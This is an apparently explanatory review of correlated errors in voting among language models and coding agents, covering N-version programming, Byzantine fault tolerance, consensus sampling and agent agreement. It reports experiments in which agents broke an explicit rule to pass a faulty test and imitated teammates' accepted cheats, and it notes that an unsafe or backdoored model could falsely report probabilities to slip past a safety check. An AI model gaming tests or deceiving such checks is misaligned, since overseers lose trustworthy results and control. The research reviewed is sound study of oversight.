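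Operators can also run one model several times on the same question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and take the most common answer. This corrects errors caused by unlucky token choices, but every attempt uses the same weights, so errors that come from the weights may recur across attempts.

### What independence is worth

Suppose three voters each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and voters who are wrong always choose the same wrong answer. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three are. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

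$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028 .$$

Now suppose half of each voter's errors have a shared cause, such as a mistake in a textbook that all three learned from. The shared cause makes all three voters wrong on 5% of the questions. On the other 95%, each voter errs independently with probability q = 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053, which keeps its total at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

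$$0.05 + 0.95\,\big(3q^2(1-q) + q^3\big) \approx 0.058 .$$

More voters help only with the independent errors:

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for one reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that even a rare shared cause can dominate the risk when separate failures are even less likely to coincide. Two independent safety barriers that each fail once in 100 times fail together once in 10,000 times. Adding a shared cause that disables both once in 1,000 times makes joint failure about eleven times as likely. Designers reduce this risk by giving the barriers different sensors, signal paths and power supplies. *AI Alignment Strategies from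 a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about AI safety techniques, since combining several of them helps much less if they fail in the same situations.

A common way to express the loss is as an effective number of voters. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, then n voters give as steady a vote as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example with a shared cause, ρ is about 0.47, so three voters are worth about 1.5, and no number of voters is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.1. *Odds Law* (2026) adds that correlation does not always set a floor under the error rate. If a shared cause only lowers each voter's accuracy from 95% to 60% on some questions, a large enough majority will still be right on them. The floor comes from questions on which the shared cause makes most voters wrong.

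Voting can also do better than these figures, because voters who are wrong don't always choose the same wrong answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the most common answer can be right even when most voters are wrong. If four of ten voters give the correct answer and the other six each give a different wrong one, the correct answer wins the vote.

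### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each result. The method delivers its promised reliability only if the versions fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept this assumption for hardware that wears out, but that this does not justify assuming it for design mistakes.

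In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

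The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

All the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved versions from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result in borderline cases because of rounding.

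Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot settle the question of reliability for the most critical systems. Showing with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a billion inputs would take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

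#### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times if the failures had been independent.

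Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Different agents made the same mistake in different programming languages.

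Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times and the worst single program 10,469 times. The remaining failures are almost exactly what the shared mistake would produce, because in nearly a third of the groups at least two of the three programs seem to have contained it.

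*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 12 models, 224 problems and five programming languages. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), majority votes among five programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true, so part of the difference comes from the questions rather than from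 similarity between the models. A tempting wrong option is still a shared cause of error, so it weakens a vote among the models just as similarity between them would.

More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Choosing models from different companies gives little protection against shared errors. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors only two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge other models' answers and found that the judges' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one.

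Some evidence for shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation. If half the events happened and two forecasters gave independent random answers with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

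Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured what correlation does to voting. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to accept or reject claims, solutions to mathematical problems, programs and answers to questions. In their model, each voter's judgement has a shared random part and an individual one, and ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. (This ρ is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.) If each voter is right with probability p, a majority vote of infinitely many voters is still wrong with probability

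$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. At that value, infinitely many voters who are each wrong 10% of the time would still be wrong 4.9% of the time together, almost the same as the floor in the textbook example.

For repeated attempts by one model, the median ρ was 1.00, and voting among three attempts gained almost nothing. In a simulated prediction market described in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies for competition mathematics did not help either.

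A vote among models can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since giving every model an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one.

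### Errors that spread between agents

Models that err independently when they work alone can stop doing so when they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one faulty test rejected every correct program. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test.

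In one experiment, agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

In networks of 256 agents that started with a single planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall share of agents that cheated after three rounds from 30% to 12%. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

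Models can therefore be less independent in use than when they are tested separately. A panel avoids this particular problem if its members vote before they see one another's answers, which rules out methods in which models debate first.

### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI safety

deVadoss and Artzt propose applying the theory of Byzantine failures to AI systems directly. Their design has 3f + 1 AI modules, ideally with different architectures, training data and suppliers, and assumes that at most f are faulty. The modules agree on each decision through an established protocol called Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. One module proposes a decision, and the others tell each other which proposal they received. A module commits to the proposal once 2f + 1 modules, or three out of four, have confirmed it.

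The protocol guarantees that all sound modules act on the same decision, even if the proposing module sends different proposals to different modules. deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the guarantee no longer holds if a single flaw affects more than f modules, and modules with the same bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

The protocol also assumes that sound replicas all compute the same output. Four sound driving modules might each choose a different action, such as braking, slowing down, changing lanes or continuing, and then no three would agree. deVadoss and Artzt suggest limiting the outputs to a short list of commands, which makes agreement more likely but does not ensure it.

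The number of votes needed should also depend on how serious a mistake would be, whereas Byzantine thresholds depend only on the number of faulty members. In one of Li and Hai's examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the fifth module is right, the vote has overruled the only correct answer. A car that brakes whenever one module detects a person would make more unnecessary stops but hit fewer people. Li and Hai found that choosing the threshold according to the seriousness of each kind of mistake reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also allowing for correlated errors raised the reduction to 16%.

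### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a guarantee that does not require models to give identical answers. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their method picks a model at random, has it generate an answer, and calculates how likely each of the k models was to generate that answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

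$$\frac{\text{mean of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{mean of all } k \text{ probabilities}} .$$

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer at all.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models assign an answer probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the method accepts it with probability 0.009/0.010, or 90%. If the unsafe model assigns a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the two safe models each assign it one in a billion, the method accepts it about six times in a billion.

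Kalai and colleagues proved that the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the safest s models. If those models average one harmful output in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. The proof holds for any set of outputs, so no one has to define "harmful" in advance.

The drawback is that the method may refuse to answer. If most of the models are safe, the probability of a refusal depends on how much their likely answers overlap. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this probability is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50. In long free text, the overlap can be exponentially small because there are many ways to say the same thing. With an overlap of one in a million, the bound is close to 100% even for R = 50, so the method could refuse almost every time.

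In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary sources of images with one that hid a credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never leaked it in 30 trials, and with R = 4 it never refused. They call this a sanity check, since the unsafe source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them easy to reject.

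The guarantee also requires correct probabilities. If the unsafe model in the earlier example could falsely report a probability of 0 for its harmful answer, the method would accept that answer 75% of the time. The operator therefore has to run the models, or at least trust whoever calculates the probabilities. The guarantee is of little use if the safe models share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against the many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that work on most current models.

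### Can language-model agents agree?

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents can reach agreement by talking to one another. They gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. At most a third of the agents were faulty, and faulty agents had to send the same message to everyone. Classical algorithms guarantee agreement under these conditions.

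The agents had no such guarantee, because they followed a prompt instead of an algorithm. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of two small models from the Qwen3 family succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. A fixed rule such as "everyone takes the smallest number" would have succeeded every time. Faulty agents made agreement rarer, but most failures were runs that reached the time limit, and groups seldom settled on a wrong result.

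In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used an ordinary program, rather than the model, to filter the numbers that agents received from each other. Before an agent saw the others' numbers, the program removed the B largest and B smallest, where B was the number of faulty agents. With 15 honest agents and a small Llama model, the filter raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Without it, the rate with four faulty agents was between 0% and 50%, depending on how randomly the agents chose their tokens.

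The filter worked even when more than a third of the agents were faulty, but only because those agents proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the honest agents' range. The classical proof also doesn't guarantee the high success rate measured here, because it requires a fixed rule for the step after filtering, and the language model chose the next number instead.

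#### Six faulty agents out of seven?

The first experiment in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not support the paper's claim that groups of language-model agents can tolerate six faulty members out of seven, far beyond the classical limit of two. The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly, and the groups' initial accuracy on the mathematics test was 63% to 71%. If six of the seven agents had always been wrong, initial accuracy could not have exceeded 14%.

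In the main experiment, only one agent in seven started with the right answer, but the whole group could end up adopting it. The method measures each agent's confidence and gives more weight to confident agents. In its most successful version, a small classifier trained on examples marked right or wrong estimates confidence from the model's internal values. That classifier is a trusted component that recognises correct answers, and the classical limit assumes nobody has such a component. The tests also used only ten selected questions per task.

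A version in which agents state their own confidence has a more basic problem because a Byzantine agent can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) raises this objection and instead has the receiving agent assess each message. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has several agents score every answer and combines the scores with a kind of median. This method works if most of the scoring agents are honest.

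### Wrong with every part working

All these proposals assume that a replica is right if it runs its program correctly. The assumption comes from classical fault tolerance, which defines a faulty part as one that departs from its specification. A trained network, however, can perform every calculation correctly and still give a wrong answer, because its training data contained a mistake or because it learned a rule that fits the training examples but fails on other inputs.

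Such an answer is still a failure by the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, since the service departs from what it should be. The fault arose in training, so every copy of the model contains it. The theorems about replicas remain true but do not apply here, because they assume that at most f of the n copies are faulty.

With different models, the set of faulty models changes from question to question, because a model that is right about contract law may be wrong about tax law. One can apply a threshold to each question separately, but nobody knows the number of faulty models, f, in advance. If the models share most of their errors, f can jump from zero on one question to almost all of the models on the next.

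Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. In the Byzantine generals problem, the loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, but that order can be a bad one. Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

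#### When are two answers the same?

A vote also needs a way to decide which answers match. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but was already a problem for Knight and Leveson, whose programs could get slightly different numbers by calculating the same quantity in different ways. They gave every programmer the same comparison function, which treated nearly equal numbers as equal. When Ron and colleagues reused the specification, this function caused a new disagreement, because two mathematically equivalent ways of comparing an angle gave different results near the limit.

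Near-equality can also make the vote ambiguous. If answers within 0.1 of each other count as equal, then 1.0 matches 1.1 and 1.1 matches 1.2, but 1.0 does not match 1.2. In free text, two correct summaries may have no sentence in common, and two nearly identical ones may differ in a crucial number. A language model can judge whether two summaries match, but it may make the same mistakes as the models that wrote them.

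Researchers disagree even about how similar models' free-text answers are. An earlier paper described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind" because their answers to open-ended prompts were so alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, so much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this, and they leave open whether the effect is real.

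### Diversity, abstention and checkable answers

One response to shared errors is to make the models more different. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance. For language models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting companies or model families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. Voting can work well when errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can pick out correct answers better than models trained to grade each step of the reasoning. But if the most accurate models also share the most errors, an operator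 may have to give up accuracy to get diversity.

Another response is to give no answer when the models disagree. If three independent models are each wrong 10% of the time, requiring all three to agree leaves 27% of questions unanswered, but only about 0.14% of the answers are wrong. If half of each model's errors have a shared cause, 14% of questions go unanswered and 5.8% of the answers are wrong, the same rate as with a simple majority. Abstaining removes most of the errors that the models make separately, but it doesn't remove errors with a shared cause, because the models then agree on the wrong answer.

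The strongest protection is a check that does not depend on the models' opinions, such as running a program on test cases or verifying a proof step by step. Because the check rejects wrong answers, a panel needs only one correct member instead of a majority. In the test on Colombian law, a perfect check would have raised the panel's accuracy from 84.3% to 98.4%, the share of questions that at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. But few legal questions have such a check, and the check itself has to be correct. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check rejected every correct program and accepted the cheats.
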